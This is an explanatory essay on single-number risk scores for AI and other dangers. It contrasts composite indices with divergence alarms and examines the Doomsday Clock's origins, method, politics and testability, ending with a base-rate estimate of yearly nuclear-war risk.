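# Single-number AI risk scores and doomsday clocks: what they tell policymakers

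## One score or a disagreement between measures: two ways to warn

A risk score sums up the overall state of a danger in a single reading, like the dial beside a forest road that points to "high" fire danger. The best known is probably the Doomsday Clock, on which a magazine founded by atomic scientists shows how close the world is to catastrophe as time left before midnight. Similar readings now exist for artificial intelligence. A business school keeps an AI clock, and researchers and executives give percentage estimates of the chance that AI will end in catastrophe. Many of the officials who decide on AI rules, budgets and inspections are not specialists, and a single reading is the part of a warning that is easiest for them to understand.

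An analyst can also track several measures that normally agree and warn when they diverge, instead of merging them into one score. Investors do this with the interest rates on short-term and long-term government bonds. This kind of warning gives more detail than a score, but somebody has to explain it, and a busy minister may not have time for the explanation.

### The basic terms

A *headline score* is one number, level, colour or clock time that its makers present as the overall state of a risk, like the reading on the roadside dial. A committee can choose it through discussion, without any arithmetic.

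A *composite index* combines several measures into a single headline score under a stated rule. Wind chill, for example, combines air temperature and wind speed in a published formula to give one figure for how cold bare skin will feel. Anyone with the two inputs can repeat the calculation. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) includes "an underlying model" in its definition of such an index. Wind chill's model comes from the physics of heat loss, but many indices have no basis that solid.

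An *ordinal scale* ranks states as higher or lower without fixing the distances between them. The one, two or three chillies beside curries on a menu form an ordinal scale. A three-chilli curry is hotter than a two-chilli curry, but not necessarily 50% hotter.

A *divergence alarm* is a warning that someone raises because measures that usually move together have moved apart. For example, suppose a driver has covered 600 kilometres since last filling up, but the fuel gauge still shows a full tank. Fuel normally falls as distance increases, so the driver knows that something needs explaining, but not yet what. The gauge may be stuck, or someone else in the family may have filled the tank.

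### Legibility and what it costs

*Policy legibility* is how easily a non-specialist official can grasp a warning and connect it to a decision. The idea of legibility comes from the Yale political scientist James C. Scott, who used the word for the simplification that lets a state see what it governs and act on it. His Cato Unbound essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) describes a small road between the Connecticut towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, as do people in several other nearby towns with their own roads to Durham. These names work well for locals but wouldn't for an ambulance dispatcher. On state maps, the road is Route 77.

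*Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998) develops this idea using the forests of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. The crown mainly wanted revenue from its forests, so its officials reduced them to a single number, the yearly yield of timber. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made an early attempt to measure the timber precisely. His assistants walked side by side through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five tree sizes, and put a nail of the matching colour in every tree. They then subtracted the leftover nails from the number they had started with to count the trees in each size class. From that count and some assumptions about prices, the foresters could work out the revenue of the whole forest. This accounting left out grazing, twigs for kindling, bark for medicines and nearly all the wildlife.

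Scott grants that officials do not need, and should not want, a full description of a forest or a town, so he does not treat their simplifying as stupidity. They need enough to do a few particular jobs, and the foresters could take in the whole forest from a desk only by narrowing their view. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott on Cato Unbound, made a stronger case for legibility, arguing that a state cannot protect people in places it cannot see.

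Foresters went on to plant forests that matched their tables, mostly spruce or pine of a single age in straight rows with the underbrush cleared. The first crop grew very well because it drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Once that soil was used up, growth fell. Scott cites a production loss of 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce.

The French tax on doors and windows, which lasted until 1917, caused a different problem. Counting openings from the street was an easy way to estimate the size of a house, but peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as they could, and their health suffered. A simplified measure can keep officials from seeing what it leaves out, and it can also change how people behave once they know what officials are counting. A public score for AI safeguards would give companies a similar reason to improve whatever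 the score includes.

Scott gives the example of a farmer who reports that a plot yields between four and seven baskets of rice, while another reports a ten-year average of 5.6. The range is more useful to a family that worries about bad years, even though the average looks more exact.

### Four measures, two profiles

Suppose a government scores AI risk on four measures, each from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk. They are the capability that AI systems show in tests, how widely the economy uses them, how many incidents people report, and how weak the safeguards are. A score of 1 for safeguards means that they look strong. Here are two invented profiles:

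| Profile | Tested capability | Economic use | Reported incidents | Weakness of safeguards | Average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 |

A civil servant who works from the average can send the minister the same line, "AI risk stands at 5 out of 10," about a country where every measure is middling and about a country that relies heavily on very capable systems but reports almost no trouble with them. The line is short and the minister can repeat it in parliament, but it hides the difference between the two countries.

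If the four scores have also stayed within two points of each other for years, a civil servant who bases warnings on the gap between them would write of profile B, "Our AI risk measures normally agree, and they are now 8 points apart." The minister would then naturally ask which measure to believe.

The gap between the scores has at least three possible explanations. Perhaps the safeguards really are strong, and that is why powerful systems in wide use do so little harm. Perhaps few people report incidents and the safeguards score rests on companies' own descriptions of their precautions, in which case both 1s are wrong. Or harm may lag behind use, and the incident score will climb next year. A minister who accepts the first explanation would protect the safeguards and otherwise leave things alone. One who suspects bad reporting would make reporting compulsory and send in independent testers,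 and one who expects a lag would prepare for incidents that have not happened yet. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, so the minister has to trust somebody who knows how each score was produced to explain the gap. Ministers can also cite whichever scores support what they already want to do, using the two 1s to justify inaction or the two 9s to justify acting.

A warning based on the gap between measures would also miss cases where every measure is equally bad. A country that scored 9 on all four measures would have a gap of 0, the same as profile A or a country that scored 1 on all four.

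The single number also depends on the formula used to combine the measures. The OECD warns that a composite index may "disguise serious failings in some dimensions" when its construction is not transparent, and its handbook covers formulas that let a good score make up less fully for a bad one. A common choice is the geometric mean, which for four measures is the fourth root of their product. Profile A still comes out at 5. For profile B the product is 9 × 9 × 1 × 1 = 81, and the fourth root of 81 is 3, so B now looks safer than A. Low scores pull the geometric mean down more than an ordinary average. That is sensible in an index of well-being, where low is bad, but backwards in an index of risk, where low is good. A rule that takes the worst measure gives B a 9. Profile B is a 3, a 5 or a 9, depending on the rule, while A is a 5 under all of them.

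The choice of weights causes a similar problem. B scores 7.4 if capability and use count for 40 percent each and the other two measures for 10 percent each, but 2.6 if those weights are swapped.

A deeper problem arises if the 0-to-10 scales are only ordinal, because the middle label could then be any number between 1 and 9. Changing it from 5 to 3 lowers A's average to 3, below B's 5, while changing it to 7 makes A look more dangerous than B, though nothing about AI has changed. The gap is slightly more reliable, since A's four scores still match and B's still don't, whatever the labels. But the size of a gap on such a scale means no more than the size of an average, and both calculations depend on a judgment that a 9 for economic use is as worrying as a 9 for tested capability.

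### Speed, fuel and the case for one number

The best-known argument against merging measures comes from economics. In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on how to measure economic performance and social progress. In its 2009 report, the commission compared the problem to driving a car. A meter that showed only the sum of the car's speed and its remaining fuel would not help the driver. A car doing 100 kilometres an hour with 10 litres left and a car doing 60 with 50 litres left would both show 110, though only the first needs to refuel soon. The commission objected to any figure that combined how well people live now with whether they can keep living that well. A score that adds AI's economic use to the weakness of its safeguards is open to the same objection.

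The car argument supports showing measures separately on a dashboard, but it does not by itself support a divergence alarm. Speed and fuel don't normally move together, so a gap between them means nothing. A divergence alarm needs measures that have moved together in the past, so the invented example had to include such a record. If capability and use had been far ahead of incidents for a decade, profile B would describe an ordinary year.

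The usual reply is that a summary gets attention and a dashboard doesn't. Sen had heard this by 1989, when the economist Mahbub ul Haq, who was planning the United Nations' first *Human Development Report*, asked him to help devise a measure of welfare and wanted just one number. Sen told the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* (2004) that he had called this very vulgar, and that ul Haq had agreed, saying he wanted a measure "just as vulgar as GNP except it is better." Sen gave in and helped to build the Human Development Index, which became the most widely accepted measure for comparing welfare between countries. He later took a relaxed view of the index, which he thought succeeds if it makes people question national income as a measure and they don't stop there.

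The choice between a single score and several measures is still disputed. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators but acknowledges that when one improves and another gets worse, the dashboard cannot show whether the country is better off overall. The group, whose members included Stiglitz, wanted to add a few headline figures but, after long deliberation, could not agree on even one. Combining income and inequality into one figure, for example, requires a judgement about how much a society minds inequality, which no formula can supply.

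Bizikova and Adhikari, who surveyed the reactions, found that commentators disagreed about whether only a composite index can compete with GDP. *'Beyond GDP' Requires Replacement Not Just Additional Metrics* (2026), published in *Social Indicators Research*, argues more bluntly that a better single figure has to replace GDP, and that the separate indicators would then work better too. In *On dashboards and indicators with TP2* (2026), the International Panel on Social Progress, a network of scholars, asks for a summary figure with its components documented just as prominently, and prefers to start from a theory of what the figure should measure.

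That last condition is hard to meet for AI. Statistical offices can measure incomes and lifespans, however they then use them. No agreed theory connects test scores, adoption and incident reports to the chance of a disaster, so the weights in an AI index are closer to guesses. Ul Haq's reply is a strong reason to publish a headline score, but it doesn't make the score more credible, because a number attracts attention whether or not it is any good.

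### Four questions for any warning

Four questions help a reader to judge a warning, whether it arrives as a clock, a colour, a percentage or a gap between measures.

A risk score of 5 out of 10 might be a probability, a rank or a committee's general impression. If the warning is instead a disagreement between measures, the reader needs to know which measures disagree and how far apart they usually are.

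If the invented country moves from profile A to profile B, two of its measures rise by four points and two fall by four, so the average stays the same. A score can also change when the danger has not, because its makers revised the weights or added a new topic.

A *protective action* is a costly step that someone takes because of a warning, such as posting extra guards or delaying the release of an AI model. Some scores come with a list of protective actions for each level. Without such a list, an official may fully understand the score and still not know what to do.

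A reading is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Checking the arithmetic is not enough, because 9, 9, 1 and 1 average 5 but the risk might still be nothing like 5. *Stated criteria* are published conditions that fix which reading should follow from the evidence, and they help because outsiders can use them to catch the makers in a mistake. For probabilities, the test is *calibration*, which is how closely the stated chances match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. A forecast of a catastrophe that can happen only once can't be tested this way, so anyone who wants to check it needs other evidence, perhaps the forecaster's record on smaller questions.

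## The Doomsday Clock: how it is set, whom it reaches and whether it can be wrong

The Doomsday Clock is a picture of a clock face set shortly before midnight, which stands for the moment when people destroy their civilisation with technologies they made. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a non-profit magazine in Chicago, publishes the Clock and announces its time each January. Since 27 January 2026 it has stood at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest yet. A board of experts agrees on the time through discussion, without a formula, so the Clock is a headline score but not a composite index.

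### From a magazine cover to a board of experts

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had helped build the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin as a newsletter in 1945. When it became a magazine in June 1947, the co-editor Hyman Goldsmith asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had worked on the bomb, to design a cover. Kennette Benedict, who ran the Bulletin from 2005 to 2015, writes in *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015, republished by Transcend) that Langsdorf first considered using the symbol for uranium. After listening to the scientists argue about what they had made, she drew a clock instead, to suggest that little time was left to get the weapons under control. She said she put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye."

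So the first reading was not based on how dangerous the world was in 1947, yet all the later ones start from it. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the hand from seven minutes to midnight to three. If Langsdorf had thought twenty minutes looked better, the same four-minute move would have left the Clock at sixteen.

Rabinowitch was a scientist who spoke fluent Russian and helped to lead the international disarmament movement. He decided on every move himself, after talking with scientists and officials in many countries, and explained his reasons in the magazine. When he died in 1973, the Bulletin's Science and Security Board took over. These are some of the Clock's settings since 1947:

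| Year | Time to midnight | Share of a 12-hour dial | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | 0.97% | The artist liked the look |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | 0.42% | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | 0.28% | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | 1.67% | Treaty ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | 2.36% | End of the Cold War and deep cuts in nuclear arsenals |
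| 2015 | 3 minutes | 0.42% | Climate change and new nuclear weapons programmes |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | 0.23% | Nuclear and climate dangers, made worse by online disinformation |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | 0.21% | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | 0.21% | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | 0.20% | Rivalry between the major powers |

The Bulletin counts 27 changes to the clock since 1947. The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* counted 24 by 2022, 16 toward midnight and eight away from it, and all three since then have been toward midnight. The clock last moved away from midnight in 2010, after a United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen and while the United States and Russia were negotiating new cuts in their arsenals.

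Outsiders know only roughly how the board reaches its decision. Benedict wrote that it met twice a year and followed figures such as the number of nuclear weapons, the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and the rate of sea-level rise. It also considered things that are harder to count, such as whether governments keep the agreements they sign. Members consult both colleagues in other fields and the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, a larger group that included 16 Nobel laureates in 2015 and eight in 2026.

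When the science writer Michael Lemonick asked for more detail in January 2016, for Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, told him that its policy was not to reveal the specifics. Mecklin did say that the time doesn't come from an equation and represents the best judgement of experts who know these dangers in detail. The physicist Lawrence Krauss, then chair of the Board of Sponsors, gave more detail two years later in The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* He said that the members explore each danger, discuss it at great length and eventually converge on a number, and "that number is frankly arbitrary."

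### The 2026 setting and its treatment of AI

For its first sixty years the Clock was about nuclear war. The board first considered climate change in 2007. According to CEI-Iscte, a research centre for international studies in Lisbon, emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence, became a factor from 2015 onwards. The board now also considers biological threats.

The latest statement from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' board, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), blames a failure of leadership for the four-second move. The board wrote that Russia, China, the United States and other powers had become more aggressive and nationalistic during 2025, and that their cooperation was breaking down. It pointed to three conflicts involving nuclear powers: in Ukraine, between India and Pakistan, and over Iran. It also noted that New START, the last major treaty limiting American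 and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was about to expire. The section on biology begins with mirror life, synthetic cells built from mirror images of natural molecules. Such cells might escape the controls that keep natural organisms in check.

The board discusses AI mostly as something that makes these other dangers worse. AI could help someone design a pathogen that people have no defence against, and it could fill public debate with false information just when governments need to agree on war, pandemics and climate. The board is also worried that the United States, Russia and China are all building AI into their armed forces. The statement's chapter on disruptive technologies discusses a remark by the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces. The commander said that a human would always make the final decision to use a nuclear weapon, but that AI might become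 part of the systems that advise that person. The board is concerned that people may rely too heavily on advice from a system whose workings they can't inspect.

The board criticised the Trump administration for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety, and noted that American officials and industry lobbyists were pressing the European Union to delay or weaken parts of its AI Act. It called for talks between the United States, Russia and China on military AI, above all in nuclear command. Neither text covers the possibility that AI systems might escape human control, which is the whole subject of the AI Safety Clock. The board also didn't say how many of the four seconds were due to AI, so an official who works only on AI can't tell whether the danger from AI grew.

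The time has not changed since. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026) issue still listed it as 85 seconds to midnight, and Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026) gives January 2027 as the date of the next announcement. A reader in December 2026 therefore sees a judgement about the events of 2025.

### What worldwide attention is worth

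Lemonick told his readers that they almost certainly don't read the Bulletin, but that its Clock makes headlines around the world every time the hand moves. CBS News (2026) covered the January 2026 announcement in the United States, and Japan's science and technology agency, JST, also reported it. The Bulletin says that more than half of its website's visitors come from outside the United States and that half are under 35. Few other scientific bodies could get the same coverage for a statement about nuclear command systems and mirror bacteria.

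Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's president, relied on this point when she defended the Clock in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026). She asked whether a plain statement from a group of scientists would have the same global reach. Joseph Cirincione, who has worked on nuclear policy for decades and once ran the Ploughshares Fund, which funds work against nuclear weapons, told the same reporter that the Clock is probably the most cited measure of nuclear risk in the world. He said that others had tried to invent a rival symbol but none had come close, and that the Bulletin would be foolish to give up something that works.

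The Clock certainly works as publicity. A typical example is *85 Seconds to Disaster* (Angus, 2026), a newsletter about Russian sabotage and the war in Ukraine by Charlie Angus, a former Canadian member of parliament. It opens with two short sentences that any reader could follow, giving the Clock's time and saying that it had never been so close to midnight. Angus then dates the Clock's creation to 1949, two years late, but the error doesn't affect his argument, because people who use the symbol rarely need to know more about it than the current time.

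Whether this attention changes what governments do is harder to establish. Krauss argued that governments will do nothing about a danger unless the public is worried, so scientists should use emotional tools if necessary. Public pressure seems to have mattered in one case described in the Bulletin's own history of the Clock. *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* credits protesters in Western Europe, rather than the Clock, with inspiring the 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. The day after the Bulletin moved the hand to two minutes in January 2018, YouGov (2018) asked 4,535 American adults what effect the move would have on political figures around the world. The most common answer drew only 36 percent. The poll measured what the public expected of politicians, and checking those expectations would require evidence from the politicians' later decisions.

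In *A Timely Prophet?* (2010), Juha Vuori, a Finnish scholar of international relations, treats each reset of the Clock as a "securitization move", security scholars' term for an attempt to persuade an audience that something they value is under threat and needs urgent protection. Here, the thing under threat is the whole of humanity. When the Bulletin moves the hand back, it is telling its audience that the emergency has eased. A securitization move is a speech act, which means that saying the words is itself a way of doing something, as when a chairman declares a meeting open. On this view, a reset is more like a political speech than a measurement, and the natural test is whether it persuaded anybody.

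Vuori notes that the scientists' written arguments appeal to reason, while the image of the clock appeals to feeling. He also doubts that an image with nothing to anchor it could make people accept a new threat that institutions had not already recognised. If he is right, a clock is better for reminding people about nuclear war, which they already fear, than for introducing them to mirror life or AI in nuclear command.

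### A secret method and several dangers at once

In a 2023 New Statesman column, *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, James Ball complained that the Bulletin's name gives the Clock scientific authority even though the Clock has no formal methodology and shows no sign of peer review. Benedict answered that the board works like a doctor, who looks at test results and X-rays, talks to the patient's family and then makes a judgement.

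The comparison with a doctor's diagnosis is fair in that experts often know more than they can put into a rule. But a second doctor can look at the same X-ray, and over the years a hospital learns which of its doctors are usually right. The Bulletin publishes a long explanation with each setting, so an outsider can check facts such as whether a treaty was about to expire. The outsider can't check the step from those facts to 85 seconds, because the same text could have appeared under a clock showing 80 or 88. The Bulletin could test its judgement without revealing any secrets by giving the same evidence to two separate boards and publishing the time each one chose.

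Michael Rühle, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, raised a related doubt in *The Trouble with Doomsday* (2017). He argued that a physicist who can design a weapon isn't thereby an authority on whether statesmen will use it, and that a Nobel Prize in biology doesn't qualify someone to judge nuclear deterrence. The board Lemonick described included policy experts alongside physicists and climate scientists, which partly answers this objection, but nobody in any profession has a track record of judging how close the world is to nuclear war.

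Lemonick complained mainly that the board puts dangers with very different timescales on one dial. A nuclear war could be over within hours, but the Greenland ice sheet would take a century or more to melt even in the worst case. One minute on the Clock could therefore stand for anything from a day to a hundred years. The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* adds that a nuclear war would have a definite starting moment, whereas climate change brings a series of worsening consequences, none of which is obviously midnight. Rühle thought that adding cyberattacks and genetic engineering had made the message even less clear.

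Benedict replied that the dangers are connected. More nuclear power would cut carbon emissions but could spread the materials for bombs, and a hotter world with less fresh water might have more wars. She compared asking which is worse to standing in a burning house and arguing about whether smoke or a falling beam will kill you. Her argument is a good reason to work on both problems, but it doesn't explain why a single clock time should cover them, since people would still want to know about each danger separately.

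Merging the risks also makes the Clock's settings harder to compare over time. The nuclear historian Stephen Schwartz, quoted in the National Interest article, said that adding climate change made it impossible to compare later settings with any from before 2007. The 1953 setting of two minutes to midnight covered only nuclear war, while the 2026 setting of 85 seconds also covers climate, biology and AI. If the Clock shows total danger, adding new dangers can only push it toward midnight, even in a year when none of them has grown. The Bulletin nevertheless announces each new record as the closest the world has ever been to catastrophe, and newspapers repeat this part of the message.

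### Hands that move both ways, but not in October 1962

Ball said that the Doomsday Clock's occasional backward jumps are hard to interpret because real clocks don't run backwards. People do seem to understand a bomb timer that somebody stops, however. Krauss accepted that the clock analogy is false but said he uses false analogies every day, because nobody can explain dark energy to the public without them.

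A more serious problem with the picture is that clocks measure time. Ball took the 90 seconds of 2023 as a length of time too short for anyone to do anything useful. University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), published by the university where several board members teach, describes the Clock as showing how much time humanity has left to avert a catastrophe, but it also quotes Bell calling the Clock a metaphor for the amount of danger. Time left and amount of danger are different quantities. A man crossing a motorway blindfolded is in great danger for as long as he keeps walking, but nobody can say how many seconds he has left.

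The Cuban missile crisis is the hardest case for the Clock. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, but the hand stayed at seven minutes to midnight. On 24 October the chemist Harrison Brown wrote an editorial for the Bulletin on a plane to Washington, not knowing whether anyone would live to print it. "Midnight is upon us," he wrote, according to a Guardian report from sixty years later, excerpted in Slashdot's *Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk of Global Catastrophe*. The hand next moved in 1963, back to twelve minutes.

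Benedict explained that too little was known during the crisis about the standoff or how it would end. Afterwards the two governments set up a direct telephone line and signed the test ban treaty, and the Clock reflected that. This is a reasonable defence of a magazine editor, who could not have updated the cover every day. It also means that the Clock tracks slow changes, such as treaties and the size of arsenals, and barely registers a crisis that lasts days. An official who needed a warning in the middle of the Cuban crisis would have found the same time on the Clock as the month before. The board can count a close call later. It moved the hand forward in 1995, and the Bulletin's history lists among the reasons that the Russian military had mistaken a Norwegian research rocket for a missile earlier that year.

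This gap also weakens the board's claims that danger has reached a new high. In 2020 the board announced that the world's security was worse than it had ever been, even at the height of the Cold War. Its setting of 100 seconds to midnight was lower than any earlier setting. But the board never set a time for the last week of October 1962, and most people would guess that it should have been lower than 100 seconds.

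### Politics

Some critics think the Clock's setting reflects the board's political opinions. UnHerd charged that the Clock has failed to stay separate from politics and ideology. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* cites a 2020 report by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, which noted that the Bulletin did not react when North Korea tested two nuclear devices in 2016, under President Obama. The Bulletin moved the hand forward 30 seconds in January 2017, during Donald Trump's first week as president. In *Thanks to Trump, the Doomsday Clock Advances Toward Midnight*, published on the Bulletin's own site, Drollette (2017) writes that this was the first move made largely because of one person's statements.

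The full record does not fit a simple party bias. The hand also moved toward midnight in 2012 and 2015, under President Obama. Six of the eight moves away from midnight came under Republican presidents: Eisenhower, Nixon (twice), Reagan and the elder Bush (twice). Benedict made a similar defence in 2015, but overstated it by writing that the hand had moved away from midnight almost as often as toward it. By then it had moved away eight times and toward midnight thirteen times.

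Rühle's version of the charge is harder to answer. He quotes Keith Payne, an American defence analyst, as saying that the Clock seemed to respond only to nuclear tests and formal arms control. Payne exaggerated, since the board also moved the hand in 1968 over wars in Vietnam, Kashmir and the Middle East, and in 1990 after the Berlin Wall fell. But five of the eight moves away from midnight followed the signing of an arms control treaty. Rühle also says that the board moved the hand back in 2010 because it expected great things of Obama, and he calls this political advocacy, not analysis. The Bulletin did cite negotiations that had not yet produced a treaty.

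Most of these moves will seem sensible to people who believe that treaties make the world safer, but not to people who believe that strong arsenals keep the peace, however honest the board is. In its 2026 statement, the board asks Congress to repudiate "President Trump's war on renewable energy", which gives officials in his administration an easy excuse to stop reading. Cirincione had the opposite complaint. He expected the board to avoid discussing Trump's fitness for office because experts like to appear non-partisan.

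### Always nearly midnight

The reporter who interviewed Bell and Cirincione for 404 Media had covered the announcement for ten years and admitted feeling numb about it. Cirincione believes the world is seconds away from a nuclear catastrophe, but he fears that a measure so close to midnight loses its power, and he asked what a move from 89 seconds to 75 would mean. Ball and Rühle both argued that permanent alarm makes people give up. Bell replied that more people than ever are paying attention and that traffic to the Bulletin's website is up. When the reporter asked how long the Clock could go on like this, she said, "We go until midnight." Web traffic is evidence that people still look at the Clock, but some of them may then do nothing, as the critics fear. Krauss acknowledged that people who see it can become too depressed to act, though he said they can also get angry and vote.

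Ball sharpened the complaint by comparing the Clock, which has never shown more than 17 minutes to midnight, to a risk scale from 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. His figure is slightly too high. Since 17 minutes is 2.4 percent of the 720 minutes on a 12-hour dial, the Clock's lowest-risk setting would be 97.6 on a scale of 100.

The scale is probably best treated as ordinal. If so, the unused part of the dial doesn't matter, because removing the first eleven and a half hours wouldn't change the order of any two years. The settings still vary widely, from 85 seconds to 17 minutes, which is twelve times as long. The board could also defend the high readings by arguing that the world was still not safe in 1995, when more than 40,000 nuclear weapons existed several years after the Cold War ended.

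But most readers don't know which part of the dial the board uses. They see a clock that is almost at midnight, as it was when their parents were young. Rühle describes an American professor who asked her students to set their own doomsday clocks. Many of them resented the physicists' decision to start in the last fifteen minutes, and put the hands at nine, ten or eleven o'clock instead. They thought nuclear weapons were important, but had more faith in people's ability to get out of trouble. A fire-danger dial that never pointed below "very high" would have the same weakness, because drivers couldn't tell an ordinary dry week from a day when they should stay out of the forest.

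The lack of room near midnight has also changed what a move means. Krauss predicted in 2018 that the steps would get smaller, because people want some space left between the present and doomsday. The hand had moved by two minutes in 2015 and by 30 seconds in both 2017 and 2018. Later steps were smaller: 20 seconds in 2020, 10 in 2023, one in 2025 and four in 2026. The 2015 move was 120 times the size of the 2025 move, which is not a plausible measure of how much faster the world was getting worse. The size of a step depends partly on how much room is left, so it can't show how much the danger has grown.

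Krauss advised readers to ignore the exact time and watch the direction, saying that the difference between two minutes and two minutes and ten seconds was not significant. All three moves since 2020 have been of ten seconds or less, so by his standard each shows only that the board thinks things are getting worse. In 2025 the Bulletin tried to give the smallest of them more weight, explaining that, so close to the precipice, even a single second should count as a sign of extreme danger.

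### What the word "metaphor" protects

When the Bulletin moved the Clock to three minutes to midnight in January 2015, a journalist pointed out that it had been moving the Clock for 68 years and the world had not ended, and asked why anyone should believe it this time. The panel replied that it did not make forecasts. Benedict gave the same answer that year, and the Bulletin's current overview page still describes the Clock as a metaphor and a reminder.

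Calling the Clock a metaphor protects it from the bad objection that the world hasn't ended. If the board had predicted that the world would end in 2015, it would have been proved wrong when the year ended. But a warning of danger isn't wrong because a year passes safely, just as a mechanic who warns of a worn tyre isn't wrong because the car gets home. Calling the Clock a metaphor also means the board doesn't have to explain what a second measures.

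Because the clock's setting is a metaphor, neither good outcomes nor bad ones count as evidence of whether it was right. If a nuclear war began next month, the board could not claim that 85 seconds had been the right setting, because a war would have been just as compatible with three minutes or seventeen. A weather forecaster who finds that it rains on only half of the days with a 70 percent forecast can lower the next one, but the board can't learn from any event that it should have chosen 200 seconds. An official who must decide how much to spend on safer nuclear command systems also can't use a metaphor in the calculation, so a setting of 85 seconds doesn't justify spending more than a setting of 89 seconds would.

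The Bulletin doesn't always keep to its own description, though. In its 2015 and 2016 announcements the board warned that "the probability of global catastrophe is very high." Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017) calls the Clock a "globally recognized arbiter". Later statements make similar claims, and the 2026 one calls it a "universally recognized indicator" of the world's vulnerability. An indicator is supposed to go up and down with the thing it indicates. The warning of a very high probability is a claim about the world, but it can't be tested because the board gave no figure and no period. One reader might take it to mean a 10 percent chance over a century and another a 50 percent chance over ten years, and no event in 2015 or 2016 could have shown which reader was closer.

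Benedict also wrote that the catastrophe had not happened because national leaders had so far heeded warnings, opened lines of communication and signed treaties. She may well be right about some of those leaders. But if survival shows that people listened to the warnings, and a disaster would show that the warnings were justified, then neither outcome counts against the Clock. A year in which leaders ignore a warning and no catastrophe follows doesn't count against it either. The board wrote in its 2026 statement that the major powers had not heeded its warning of the year before, and 2025 still passed without a global catastrophe. This doesn't contradict the warning, because the board had said only that delay would make a catastrophe more likely.

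Parts of each announcement can still be wrong. The board stated in 2026 that China was adding warheads and that atmospheric carbon dioxide had reached 150 percent of its pre-industrial level, and anyone can check both claims. The direction of a move can also be partly checked. A move toward midnight would look absurd if arsenals had shrunk, the treaties had held and the wars had ended.

The Bulletin could turn the policies it already recommends into criteria for setting the clock. Krauss said that the board tries to name the policies that would move the hand back, and the 2026 statement lists several, including new talks between the United States and Russia on limiting their arsenals. But the board has not said how far the hand would move if those talks took place, so it could move the hand forward after they began without breaking any rule. If it promised to move the hand back by a stated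 amount once the talks produced a treaty, outsiders could hold it to that promise. The board would lose some freedom to weigh surprises, such as a new war in the month the treaty was signed, and it may consider that freedom more important than a stated criterion.

### Why survival so far proves little

The journalist's question in 2015 deserves a better answer than the panel gave. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to provide one in The Conversation (2015). He noted that someone who rolled a die many times without getting a six would eventually suspect that it was loaded. Similarly, each year without a nuclear war is some evidence that the yearly risk is not very high. From the record up to 2015, Sandberg calculated a risk of 1.4 percent a year, with a 95 percent chance that the true figure lay between 0.036 and 5.1 percent.

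Those numbers follow from a simple calculation. Suppose that in 1945 every yearly risk from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely, and that 70 years then passed without a nuclear war. A formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the average estimate after *n* quiet years at 1/(*n* + 2), which here is 1/72, or 1.4 percent. The wide range matters more than the average. If the risk were a constant 1 percent a year, there would be no nuclear war in 70 years about half the time. If it were 0.1 percent, there would be none 93 percent of the time. The 70 quiet years are therefore little evidence for one of these risks over the other, although one is ten times the other. They are strong evidence against a risk of 10 percent a year, at which 70 years without a nuclear war would happen less than once in a thousand tries.

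So the sceptical journalist's argument counts against the view that nuclear war is likely in any given year, but not against the view that it is fairly likely within a lifetime. Over a century, the bottom of Sandberg's range implies a less than 4 percent chance of nuclear war, and the top more than 99 percent. Estimating the chance of AI catastrophe is similarly difficult, with even less history to draw on.

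Sandberg did not want anybody to rely on his 1.4 percent. The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, although it changes as governments and weapons change. The calculation also ignores what is known about close calls and faulty warning systems. People react to predictions, including the Clock, and their reactions can make a prediction come true or prove false. Sandberg wrote that at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong, so an exact-looking percentage is actively misleading, and it may be better to say that the risk is unacceptably high. He compared expert judgements of this sort to the children's game in which players hear only "warmer" or "colder" and can find the hidden object without ever knowing how far away it is.

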